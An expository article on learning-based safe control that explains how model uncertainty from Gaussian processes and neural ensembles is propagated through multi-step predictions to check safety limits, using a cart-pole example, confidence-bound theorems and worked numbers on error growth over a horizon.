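# Propagating model uncertainty through multi-step predictions to check safety over a finite horizon

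## Checking a safety limit with a model learned from data

Learning-based safe control is a branch of control engineering and machine learning that deals with machines whose behaviour nobody can describe exactly in advance. A controller records what the machine does, fits a model to the recordings, and uses the model to predict where a planned sequence of actions would lead. If the predicted path might break a safety limit, the controller rejects the plan. The model's error over a single step is often small, but safety depends on the whole path. Each prediction starts from the one before it, so an early error affects every later prediction.

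The usual small example is a cart that balances a pole. The cart runs along a straight rail, the pole is hinged on top of it, and a motor pushes the cart left or right. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) simulated a cart that starts at position −2 and has to reach position 2.6 on a rail that ends at 3.0. The pole must not hit the floor, and the motor can push with a force between −5 and 5.

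The goal is close to the end of the rail, and braking the cart throws its pole forward. To slow down while keeping the pole up, the cart first has to speed up briefly towards the end of the rail, so that the pole tips backward, and then decelerate. A push that looks safe one step ahead can therefore make a crash unavoidable several steps later. Before applying a push, the controller has to check that some sequence of later pushes keeps both cart and pole within their limits.

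### States, rollouts and reachable sets

The state $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at step $t$. For the cart it has four entries: position, velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The action $u_t$ is the motor's push. The dynamics $f$ turn one state into the next,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance. A learned dynamics model $\hat f$ is a function fitted to data that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers often know part of the physics already and learn only the remainder. Koller and colleagues split $f$ into a known model plus an unknown error in this way.

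A rollout is a multi-step prediction that starts from the measured state and feeds each predicted state back into the model: $\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat x_t, u_t)$. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps.

The constraint set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the states the safety limits allow. For the cart, these are the states with a position between −10 and 3 and an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The reachable set contains every state the system could be in at step $t$, given what is unknown. It starts as a single point, the current state, and normally spreads out. Its exact shape is rarely computable for nonlinear dynamics, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a simple shape such as a box or an ellipsoid that contains the reachable set and may be larger. The plan passes if this shape lies inside $\mathcal{X}$ at every step. If the shape is much too large, the controller rejects good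 plans, which reduces performance. If it is too small to contain the whole reachable set, a plan can pass the check and still be unsafe.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The friction of the rail has a fixed but initially unknown value, which can be narrowed down using recordings of the moving cart. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which dynamics function $f$ is the true one. Gusts of wind that strike the pole cause aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself. This randomness is drawn afresh at each step, so even someone who knew $f$ perfectly could not predict the next gust.

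The effects of gusts partly cancel along a trajectory, since one may push left and the next right, but an error in the friction value is the same at every step.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a change of context can turn one into the other. For instance, with a wind sensor on the cart, the model could learn part of the gusts' effect.

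Textbooks describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, but whether it does so depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All the training samples lie at one input, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at a second input. No number of samples from the first input gives any information about the second, but a single sample at the second reveals its label. Similarly, a thousand runs of the cart around the middle of the rail may give no information about a worn patch near position 2.8. This is awkward for safety because the places where data are most needed tend to be ones the controller has good reason to avoid.

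### The goal as a probability

With random disturbances and an uncertain model, certainty is usually too much to ask for. The usual goal is

$$\Pr\left(x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for all } t = 1, \dots, H\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk, say 0.01. The words "for all" stand inside the probability, so this is a joint guarantee: the whole trajectory stays within the limits with probability at least $1-\delta$. A weaker and very common condition puts them outside:

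$$\Pr\left(x_t \in \mathcal{X}\right) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for each } t = 1, \dots, H.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the difference is large. If violations at different steps were independent, a system that only just met the per-step condition would complete all 50 steps without a violation with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. In the worst case, this probability is 0.5.

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, so a per-step risk of $\delta/H$, here 0.0002, is enough for the joint guarantee. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) note in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that this can be conservative. Boole's sum counts every violation, so a cart that leaves the rail at step 10 and stays off through step 50 is counted 41 times. Their reformulation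 instead adds up the probabilities that step $t$ is the first violation. Those events cannot overlap, so their sum is exactly the probability of failure.

In practice, methods often enforce only the weaker condition. In their review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) write the ideal problem with constraints that hold jointly in time, and they list these joint constraints among the reasons the problem can't be solved directly. *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) imposes a separate probability on each constraint. In *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Ma and Chen (2025) object that many existing schemes provide the promised guarantee at each time point but not for the trajectory as a whole.

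Papers with the same formula can also differ in what the probability ranges over. The simulated cart of Koller and colleagues is deterministic, so $\delta$ is the chance that the model's error bounds are wrong. Liu and colleagues assume known dynamics, so their $\delta$ covers only the disturbances. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) bound a probability over both the noise and the model, which is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. They note that their bounds hold only for the particular network they trained. Such a bound can be wrong for the real machine even if it is calculated correctly for the model.

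Wicker and colleagues also explain why exact answers are unavailable. The first prediction starts from a known state, but from the second step on, the model's input is itself a random variable, and the output distribution of a nonlinear network then generally has no closed form.

The methods instead aim for a trajectory bound, a sequence of sets $\mathcal{R}_1, \dots, \mathcal{R}_H$ that contains the true state at every step with joint probability at least $1-\delta$. If every $\mathcal{R}_t$ lies inside $\mathcal{X}$, the true state stays in $\mathcal{X}$ for all $H$ steps with at least that probability.

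### Gaussian processes and ensembles

To build such sets, a model has to supply an error estimate along with its prediction. Two types dominate the literature.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Given $N$ recorded inputs $z_i = (x_i, u_i)$ and the outputs $y$ observed there, it yields a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ at any new input $z$:

$$\mu(z) = k(z)^\top (K + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - k(z)^\top (K + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} k(z).$$

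The kernel $k(z,z')$ is a function, chosen by the user, that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. The vector $k(z)$ contains the kernel values between the new input and each recorded one, the matrix $K$ contains those between all pairs of recorded inputs, and $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Close to the data, the subtracted term is large and $\sigma$ is small. Far away, with the common kernels, $\sigma$ returns to its starting value. The formula for $\sigma$ does not include the observed outputs $y$, so for a fixed kernel the standard deviation reflects where the data lie, and it is only as trustworthy as the choice of kernel. GPs work well with little data, but the computation needed to fit one grows with $N^3$, and Koller and colleagues limited theirs to 150 points.

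A probabilistic ensemble consists of several neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network's predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks is used as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles can handle large datasets and abrupt changes, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground, where a smooth GP does badly. However, their error estimates are less well justified than a GP's. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, and Young shows that disagreement can depend more on how the networks were initialised and trained than on what the data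 leave uncertain.

### Where the check sits in a controller

Model predictive control (MPC) plans over a finite horizon, applies the first action, then plans again from the new state. With the safety check as a constraint, the controller searches for the action sequence that minimizes its objective function among those whose sets $\mathcal{R}_t$ stay inside $\mathcal{X}$.

A separate policy, often one still in training, proposes an action, and a safety filter lets it through or replaces it. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictive version as a special case of MPC that minimizes the squared distance between the proposed action and the first action of a plan that passes the safety check. If the policy proposes a push of 5 and the nearest push that begins a safe plan is 3, the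 filter applies a push of 3 to the cart.

Filters work with almost any policy, but the safe action nearest to the one proposed can be a poor choice. Koller and colleagues give a toy example in which the states are integers and only those at or above zero are allowed. At 0, the policy proposes a step down to a forbidden state that scores well on the objective. The nearest safe action is to stay put, so the system remains at 0 forever, even though a step up would reach the best allowed state. Their controller plans for performance and safety together, and the two plans share their first action.

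### Why a rollout of the mean proves nothing

The check that requires the least computation is to roll out the model's mean prediction and test whether it stays in $\mathcal{X}$, but this covers only one predicted trajectory, which the real system will almost surely not follow.

Suppose the rollout brings the cart to 2.9, just short of the end of the rail at 3.0. If the prediction error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the real cart runs off the rail about 16% of the time. Planning makes this worse because plans that score well on the objective often run close to the limits, and a search over many candidates tends to pick those that the model's errors make look better than they are, a problem known as model exploitation.

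Rolling out the mean prediction also doesn't reliably give the average outcome, and the average outcome isn't a reliable guide to safety. Suppose the cart starts at rest with the pole exactly upright, and the plan applies no pushes. By symmetry, the mean prediction keeps the pole upright at every step, so the rollout always stays within the limits. The real pole tips left or right at the first disturbance and falls, yet the average angle over many such falls is still zero.

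A single rollout can be used to check safety if it has an error margin. Liu and colleagues compute radii $r_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true state stays within $r_t$ of the nominal rollout at all steps jointly. If the rollout also stays at least $r_t$ from the edge of the allowed set at every step, the real trajectory is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a learned model, the radius has to cover model error as well as noise, and it is hard to find one that does so and still fits inside the allowed set.

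### Where a trajectory bound can fail

The error bound for a single step may be wrong. Koller and colleagues assume that the model's error at each relevant input is at most $\beta\sigma(z)$, where $\beta$ comes from theory. If the true error exceeds this bound even once, the state can leave its predicted set, and the later sets are no longer guaranteed to contain it. The theoretical $\beta$ can be very cautious, so they set it to 2 in their experiments. This is reasonable, but the theorem's $1-\delta$ probability guarantee does not apply to those runs.

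Propagating the set from one step to the next may miss some reachable states. $\mathcal{R}_{t+1}$ has to contain the successors of every state in $\mathcal{R}_t$, including those at its edge, where a linear approximation around the centre is least accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues show that their ellipsoids are systematically too small unless they add a term for this error. The term requires constants that are often unknown in practice. They leave it out of their benchmark runs and acknowledge that, with their simplifications, the formal guarantee no longer holds.

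Finally, even a valid bound covers only the steps up to $H$, and the cart keeps moving after that. At position 2.9 with a high speed to the right, it still satisfies every limit but can no longer avoid violating one. Koller and colleagues tested a baseline that used approximate probabilistic constraints and did nothing to ensure safety after the last step. It failed in 87.5% of runs at a horizon of 5, 10.4% at 10 and 18.7% at 15. They attributed the failures at 5 to ignoring the long-term effects of an action, and those at 15 to an optimiser that often found no admissible plan and had no fallback. Their own controller, which had no failures, also requires each plan to end in a terminal set, a region from which a known backup controller keeps the system safe from then on. It also propagates uncertainty differently from the baseline, so the terminal set may not be the only reason it did better.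 Within the baseline, however, only the horizon changed, and extending it from 5 to 10 steps removed most of the failures.

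## Confidence bounds on a single predicted step

Every trajectory bound is built from a one-step bound, which limits the gap between the model's prediction and the true next state. As before, the dynamics split into known physics $h$ and an unknown part $g$, so $f(z) = h(z) + g(z)$ with $z = (x,u)$. For a GP fitted to $g$, the usual one-step bound is

$$|\mu(z) - g(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the GP's posterior mean and standard deviation. The hard part is finding out how large $\beta$ has to be.

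An example with a single recorded step shows how $\sigma$ depends on the input. Suppose $k(z,z) = 1$ and the measurement noise has standard deviation $\lambda = 0.1$. At the recorded input, the variance formula gives $\sigma^2 = 1 - 1/1.01$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.10, roughly the noise level. At an input whose kernel value with the recorded one is 0.5, $\sigma^2 = 1 - 0.25/1.01$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.87. For the same $\beta$, the error bound is therefore almost nine times as large at the second input.

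### The assumption about the unknown function

Data can constrain $g$ between the recorded inputs only if we restrict which functions $g$ can be. The theorems therefore require $g$ to belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, $g(z) = \sum_l \alpha_l\, k(z, z_l)$, and their limits. With the common squared-exponential kernel, each term is a smooth bump, and the length-scale parameter sets its width.

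Every function $g$ in this space has a norm, which for a finite sum is given by $\|g\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(z_i, z_j)$. The theorems require a number $B$ such that $\|g\|_k \le B$. This bound limits the size of the function, so $|g(z)|$ never exceeds $B$ if $k(z,z) = 1$. It also limits how quickly the function varies. For example, suppose a function equals 1 at one input and −1 at another. Its norm can be as low as about 1.5 if the inputs are far apart, with a kernel value of 0.1 between them, but it must be at least about 4.5 if they are close together, with a kernel value of 0.9, because the function then has to drop steeply.

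Koller and colleagues use a theorem of this kind. If $\|g\|_k \le B$ and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lambda$, the bound holds at every input with probability at least $1-\delta$ for

$$\beta = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The term $B$ accounts for what $g$ might do away from the data, since without noise the error would be at most $B\sigma(z)$. The rest accounts for measurement noise. The information capacity $\gamma$ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about $g$. It depends on the kernel, and for many common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of measurements. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm approximates it with bounded error.

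With $B = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\gamma = 20$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $\beta = 1 + 0.4\sqrt{25.6}$, or about 3.0. If $\sigma(z)$ is 0.02 for some push of the cart, the true value of $g$ lies within 0.06 of the predicted one. Reducing the risk a hundredfold, to $\delta = 0.0001$, raises $\beta$ only to 3.2, while doubling $B$ raises it to 4.0. A wrong $B$ therefore affects the bound much more than the exact choice of $\delta$.

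The constant is easy to misapply, though. Imagine that the cart repeats one input 100 times. The average of the noise then has a standard deviation of $\lambda/10$, and $\sigma(z)$ is also about $\lambda/10$, so noise alone pushes the error past $2.6\,\sigma(z)$ in about 1% of datasets, however small $\lambda$ is. A noise term proportional to $\lambda$ can't cover this once $\lambda$ is small. It suits a GP whose formulas use a noise variance of about 1, which makes $\sigma(z)$ larger. For a GP that uses the true $\lambda^2$, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, give a constant without this factor:

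$$\beta = B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \lambda^{-2}K) + 2\ln(p/\delta)}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of entries in the state, each of which has its own GP and its own share of $\delta$. The matrix $K$ comes from the recorded inputs, so this version replaces the worst-case $\gamma$ with a quantity the controller can compute. If half the log-determinant is 20 and $p = 1$, then $\beta$ is about 8.0 instead of 3.0.

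In both theorems, the probability ranges over the noise in the data, while $g$ is one fixed function. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an adversary could even choose $g$, provided its norm stays within $B$. A GP also has a Bayesian reading, in which $g$ is a random draw from the GP and lies within $2\sigma(z)$ of the mean with a probability of about 95% at any given input. For typical kernels, the two assumptions are incompatible because a function drawn from the GP lies outside the RKHS with probability one, as Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) mention in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. The fixed-function version is more natural for a safety argument about a particular cart, whose friction is fixed but unknown.

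### One bound for all inputs

A pointwise bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ at each input taken separately:

$$\Pr\left(|\mu(z) - g(z)| \le \beta\sigma(z)\right) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for each } z.$$

A uniform bound holds at all inputs at once:

$$\Pr\left(|\mu(z) - g(z)| \le \beta\sigma(z) \text{ for all } z\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The pointwise version applies to an input fixed before the data are recorded, but the inputs along a trajectory aren't fixed in advance. The second input of a plan is $(x_1, u_1)$, and $x_1 = f(x_0, u_0)$ depends on the unknown $g$. The controller also chooses its actions using a model fitted to noisy data, so the noise affects which inputs the plan visits. An optimiser may well pick inputs where the noise has made the predictions too favourable.

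To prove that their predicted sets contain the true trajectory, Koller and colleagues apply the one-step bound at the states the trajectory visits. They can do this because the bound is uniform, so it covers every input, including those that nobody could have listed in advance.

Even with fixed test points, guarantees that hold for each step separately give a joint guarantee that weakens quickly as steps are added. At 95% per step, the union bound (Boole's inequality) guarantees nothing over 20 steps, because 20 failure probabilities of 0.05 add up to 1. A controller that replans a thousand times with that horizon makes 20,000 one-step predictions, so each can be allotted, on average, only 1/20,000 of the accepted risk.

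A uniform bound avoids this sum because all the predictions depend on a single event, that $g$ lies inside the band $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ everywhere. If it does, the model-error bound holds at every step of every plan. The value of $\beta$ doesn't depend on the horizon. The theorem that Prajapat and colleagues use in their work on online learning also covers every later update of the model with new data. Random disturbances still need a separate allowance.

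A bound that holds at all inputs simultaneously is wider than one that holds at a single input. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives a uniform bound by placing a grid over the input domain, applying the union bound to the $Z$ grid points, and using the smoothness of the kernel to cover the gaps. For a fixed dataset with sub-Gaussian noise, the multiplier on the noise term is $\sqrt{2\ln(4Z/\delta)}$, which increases with $Z$.

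Suppose one input variable has a range of 10, and every input must be within 0.001 of a grid point. About 5,000 grid points are enough, and with $\delta = 0.01$ the multiplier is 5.4, compared with 3.3 for a bound at one fixed input. The cart has five input variables, four for the state and one for the push. If each has a range of 10, the grid becomes enormous, but the multiplier only rises to about 10.3 because $Z$ appears inside a logarithm.

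### The constants that controllers use

Koller and colleagues chose $\beta = 2$, following *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Other groups have used 3 or 4. Under the Bayesian reading, $\beta = 2$ gives roughly a 95% band at a single input. At that level, a union bound gives almost no guarantee that 20 steps all stay within their bands.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) directly tests this habit. The researchers generated 100 random functions with norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy datasets of 100 points from each, and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average, the band failed for 2,727 of each function's 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions.

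They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system one trial at a time and tries only settings that its confidence bound marks as safe. With $\beta = 2$, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With a theoretically valid $\beta$ and $\delta = 0.01$, no run tried an unsafe setting.

These failure rates probably overstate the danger for a typical controller, because the data covered only inputs from 0 to 1, while the band was checked on inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the GP's mean is zero and $\sigma$ returns to its prior value, say 1, so a $\beta$ of 2 covers only function values between −2 and 2. A function with norm 10 can easily exceed that. Still, a controller that explores also has to make predictions beyond its data, and a constant $\beta$ of 2 doesn't adapt to the size of the unknown function.

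One reason for the habit is that the older theoretical constants were too large to be useful. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) reduced them by computing $\beta$ from the recorded dataset, as the log-determinant formula does. In its tests with 50 data points and a squared-exponential kernel, $\beta$ was about 4.2 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 4.9 for $\delta = 0.0001$. The band contained the true function in all 10,000 repetitions for each of 50 functions.

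They also tried their bound in an MPC controller for a mass on a spring with an unknown friction term. The controller's only initial information about this term was that it lay between −7 and 7. After learning from 100 samples, with $\delta = 0.001$, it could use a much larger part of the allowed states over a nine-step horizon. So a controller with a valid $\beta$ can still be useful. However, the researchers had generated the friction function themselves, so they knew its norm and kernel.

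### When nobody knows the norm

$B$ is rarely available for a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive it from what they know about a system. An engineer may know the largest friction force or how fast it changes with speed, but neither translates into an RKHS norm. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but this intuition doesn't give a numerical value.

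Guessing the norm too low or too high is risky. In another SafeOpt test, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* used a norm of 2.5 for a function whose true norm was four times as large, and 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the guarantee was supposed to limit unsafe runs to 1%. A very large guess makes the confidence band so wide that the algorithm finds no other inputs it is allowed to try.

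*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data. The norm of the fitted function tends to be too low, so the method is designed to overestimate the true norm with a statistical guarantee. The user then doesn't have to guess a bound, but the method can't provide one before there is data, when a controller may already need to act safely. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still requires the user to supply $B$, but gives it a clearer meaning by interpreting it as the mismatch between a prior model, such as a simulator, and the real system.

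### When the kernel is wrong

The theorems also treat the kernel as given. In practice, engineers choose a family of kernels and fit its parameters to data by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the recorded outputs under the model. They then compute the error bound as if the fitted parameters had been known from the start. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes this as the typical procedure. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the fit can be unreliable because the optimization may stop at a local optimum that depends on where it started.

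For the squared-exponential kernel, it matters whether the GP's length-scale is too short or too long. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe prove that their bound remains valid if the length-scale is shorter than the true one. A shorter length-scale allows more rapidly varying functions, so the true function is still among those the theorem covers. The band is wider, however, because $\sigma$ rises more quickly away from the data.

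A length-scale that is too long can invalidate the bound. In a test on 50 functions that were generated with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted with 0.5, the bound failed more often than $\delta$ allowed for 6 functions at $\delta = 0.01$ and for 13 at $\delta = 0.0001$. This is a problem for a safety controller because a long length-scale also lowers the model's predicted uncertainty far from its data.

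Their robust version of the theorem allows for a kernel that differs from the true one by a known amount. Its band contained every function in the same test, but was about 95 wide on average. A function with norm 2, like the one they plot for the correctly specified case, stays between −2 and 2 under a kernel with $k(z,z) = 1$, so the norm assumption alone gives a much narrower band, of width 4.

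### Tighter bounds and a simpler assumption

Recent work has tightened the bounds more than it has relaxed these assumptions. The bound of Teutsch and colleagues separates two sources of error that $\beta\sigma(z)$ combines. One term, $B$ times a reduced standard deviation, bounds the error from lack of data, and the other bounds the error from noise. In unexplored regions, $\sigma$ is large but noisy measurements have little influence on the prediction, so multiplying all of $\sigma$ by a noise factor makes the bound much looser than necessary.

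In simulations with up to 1,000 data points, the new bound was tighter than the log-determinant bound in every setting, and its advantage grew with the number of input variables. The noise-separating bound from the 2021 work was up to 7.5% tighter than the new bound when data were scarce, but became looser than it as the dataset grew. Another test used a controller that had to keep the next state of a one-dimensional system above a limit. With plenty of data, the controller could find a provably safe action from more starting states with the new bound than with either older bound. This test covered only one step, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain over a longer horizon.

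The new theory also covers noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution. But if the user knows only the noise variance, the multiplier grows with $\sqrt{Z}$ instead of the logarithm, and on the cart's five-variable grid it would exceed a hundred billion. Teutsch and colleagues suggest using a pointwise bound here and acknowledge that this weakens the safety guarantee. For a trajectory, a pointwise bound also brings back the problem that nobody can fix the test points in advance.

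Other recent bounds address different limitations:

- *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) replaces the probabilistic noise model with a limit on the noise's total energy and derives the tightest worst-case bound. It still needs the kernel and the norm.
- Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, avoid scaling the posterior variance. Their global result bounds the expected extreme values of the function, which is different from containing the function with probability $1-\delta$.
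- *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) provides uniform bounds for an approximate GP that can handle larger datasets, with safe MPC as the intended use.

Conformal calibration sidesteps the norm by measuring errors on held-out data, and ensemble disagreement comes with no comparable theorem.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant instead, which is a limit $L$ on the slope of the unknown function. If a measurement at one input gives $y$ and the noise never exceeds $E$, the function's value at a distance $d$ from that input is at least $y - E - Ld$. With $y = 5$, $E = 0.1$, $L = 2$ and $d = 0.5$, it is at least 3.9. The calculation uses no kernel or RKHS norm, and engineers can often estimate $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. The term $Ld$ grows with distance from the measurement, so sparse data in several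 dimensions can leave a very wide band. But if $L$ and $E$ are correct, the bound holds with certainty at every input.

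## How one-step errors grow along a trajectory

A one-step bound limits the error of a single prediction. In a rollout, the error at each later step combines the model's new one-step error with the error from earlier steps, which the dynamics may have amplified or reduced.

### The error recursion

Let $e_t = \|\hat x_t - x_t\|$ be the distance between the predicted and true states at step $t$. Both trajectories start at the measured state, so $e_0 = 0$, and both receive the same actions. From here on, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, and $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the model's one-step error.

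Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, prove how the two combine. They insert $f(\hat x_t, u_t)$, the state that would truly follow the predicted one, and split the error in two:

$$\hat x_{t+1} - x_{t+1} = \left[\hat f(\hat x_t, u_t) - f(\hat x_t, u_t)\right] + \left[f(\hat x_t, u_t) - f(x_t, u_t)\right].$$

The first bracket is the model's error at the predicted state, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The second compares the true successors of two states that are $e_t$ apart, so it is at most $L e_t$. Together they give

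$$e_{t+1} \le L\, e_t + \varepsilon.$$

The bound is $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$ after two and $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon$ after three. Summing this series over $H$ steps gives

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $H\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. If the real system also has random disturbances of size at most $\bar w$, which the rollout leaves out, $\varepsilon + \bar w$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$.

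In this proof, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, and $\varepsilon$ has to bound the one-step error at the predicted states. The controller can compute the error bound $\beta\sigma$ at those states, but $L$ depends on dynamics that nobody knows exactly. *ATLAS* (2026) proves a version in which $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned model and $\varepsilon$ has to bound the error at the true states. The controller can then compute $L$ from the model, but the true states are unknown.

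A bound can be false if it combines the computable part of each version, namely the model's $L$ and its one-step error at the predicted states. Suppose a poor model predicts that the pole will be exactly upright at the next step, whatever its current angle. The model's $L$ is 0, and its prediction is correct at the upright position, because a perfectly upright pole stays up if nothing disturbs it. The combined bound therefore stays small forever, even though a real pole that starts with a slight tilt falls over.

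### The longest horizon that fits a safety margin

Suppose the rollout stays at least a distance $m$ from the edge of the allowed set. The true state is then safe for as long as the error bound is at most $m$. For $L > 1$, solving for the horizon gives

$$H \le \frac{\ln\left(1 + m(L-1)/\varepsilon\right)}{\ln L}.$$

With a margin of 0.5, $L = 1.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the right-hand side is $\ln 6 / \ln 1.2$, or about 9.8, so the controller can verify 9 steps. The bound is 0.42 at step 9 and 0.52 at step 10. Halving the model's error to 0.01 extends the horizon to 13 steps, and a tenfold reduction to 0.002 extends it to 21, only a little more than double the original 9.

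The table gives the number of steps that fit a margin of 0.5 for other values of $L$:

| $L$ | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 18 | 34 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

More accurate models help little when $L > 1$ because $\varepsilon$ appears inside a logarithm. At $L = 1.2$, each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds at most 12.6 steps. A horizon of 50 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000011, which is about 1,800 times smaller than 0.02.

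When $L = 1$, errors add up without being amplified, so cutting the one-step error tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. When $L < 1$, the dynamics shrink old errors, and the bound levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. With $L = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the error never exceeds 0.2, so it stays within the margin.

Reducing $L$ can help as much as collecting data. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, lowering $L$ from 1.2 to 1.1 gives 13 steps, the same as halving $\varepsilon$. A controller can often lower $L$ this much through feedback that pulls the real state towards the predicted path.

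### When the bound is exact and when it is too large

Some systems do reach the bound. Suppose a system has one state variable, $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, and the model's one-step predictions are always 0.02 too high. The error then follows $e_{t+1} = 1.2\,e_t + 0.02$ exactly and reaches 0.52 at step 10. No smaller bound based only on $L$ and $\varepsilon$ can therefore hold for every system. The cart could come close to this case if its motor pushed slightly harder than the model predicts, because the error would have the same sign at every step and the unstable pole would amplify it.

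Most systems do better. The recursion assumes that the error always points in the direction in which the dynamics stretch it most, at the state where they stretch most, and that new errors never cancel old ones. Even a stable linear system can make this assumption very costly. Consider $x_{t+1} = A x_t$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One step can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.21, so $L = 1.21$. With a one-step error of up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the recursion gives a bound of more than 1,000 after 50 steps. But over five steps, every distance shrinks to less than a third of its original length, so the true error can never exceed about 0.11.

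Part of the problem is how we measure distance. If we weight the second coordinate ten times as heavily as the first, $L$ falls to 0.55. The measured one-step errors can then be up to ten times larger, but the bound still never exceeds 0.45. Ellipsoids allow this unequal weighting, whereas a single radius treats all directions alike.

Using a local $L$ can also tighten the bound. According to *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026), the recursion needs the Lipschitz constant only on the set of states the rollouts visit, which can be much smaller than the whole state space. This local constant is hard to establish because an estimate from sampled states can miss the place where the dynamics stretch distances most. The paper therefore treats a measured value below 1 as suggestive, not as a certificate.

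Collisions cause the opposite problem. If the cart's rail ends in a buffer, a cart that just reaches the buffer during a step bounces back, while one that is slightly short of it when the step ends is still moving forward. The two started the step in almost the same state, so no finite $L$ holds across the collision.

In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) show how loose a global estimate can be for neural networks. Their models predict the states of 50 connected nodes. Song and Cai estimate the growth factor by multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices by a number that describes the connections between nodes. The estimates range from 8.7 per step for nodes in a chain to 225 when every node is connected to every other. At 8.7 per step, an error would grow by a factor of about $10^{26}$ between steps 4 and 32.

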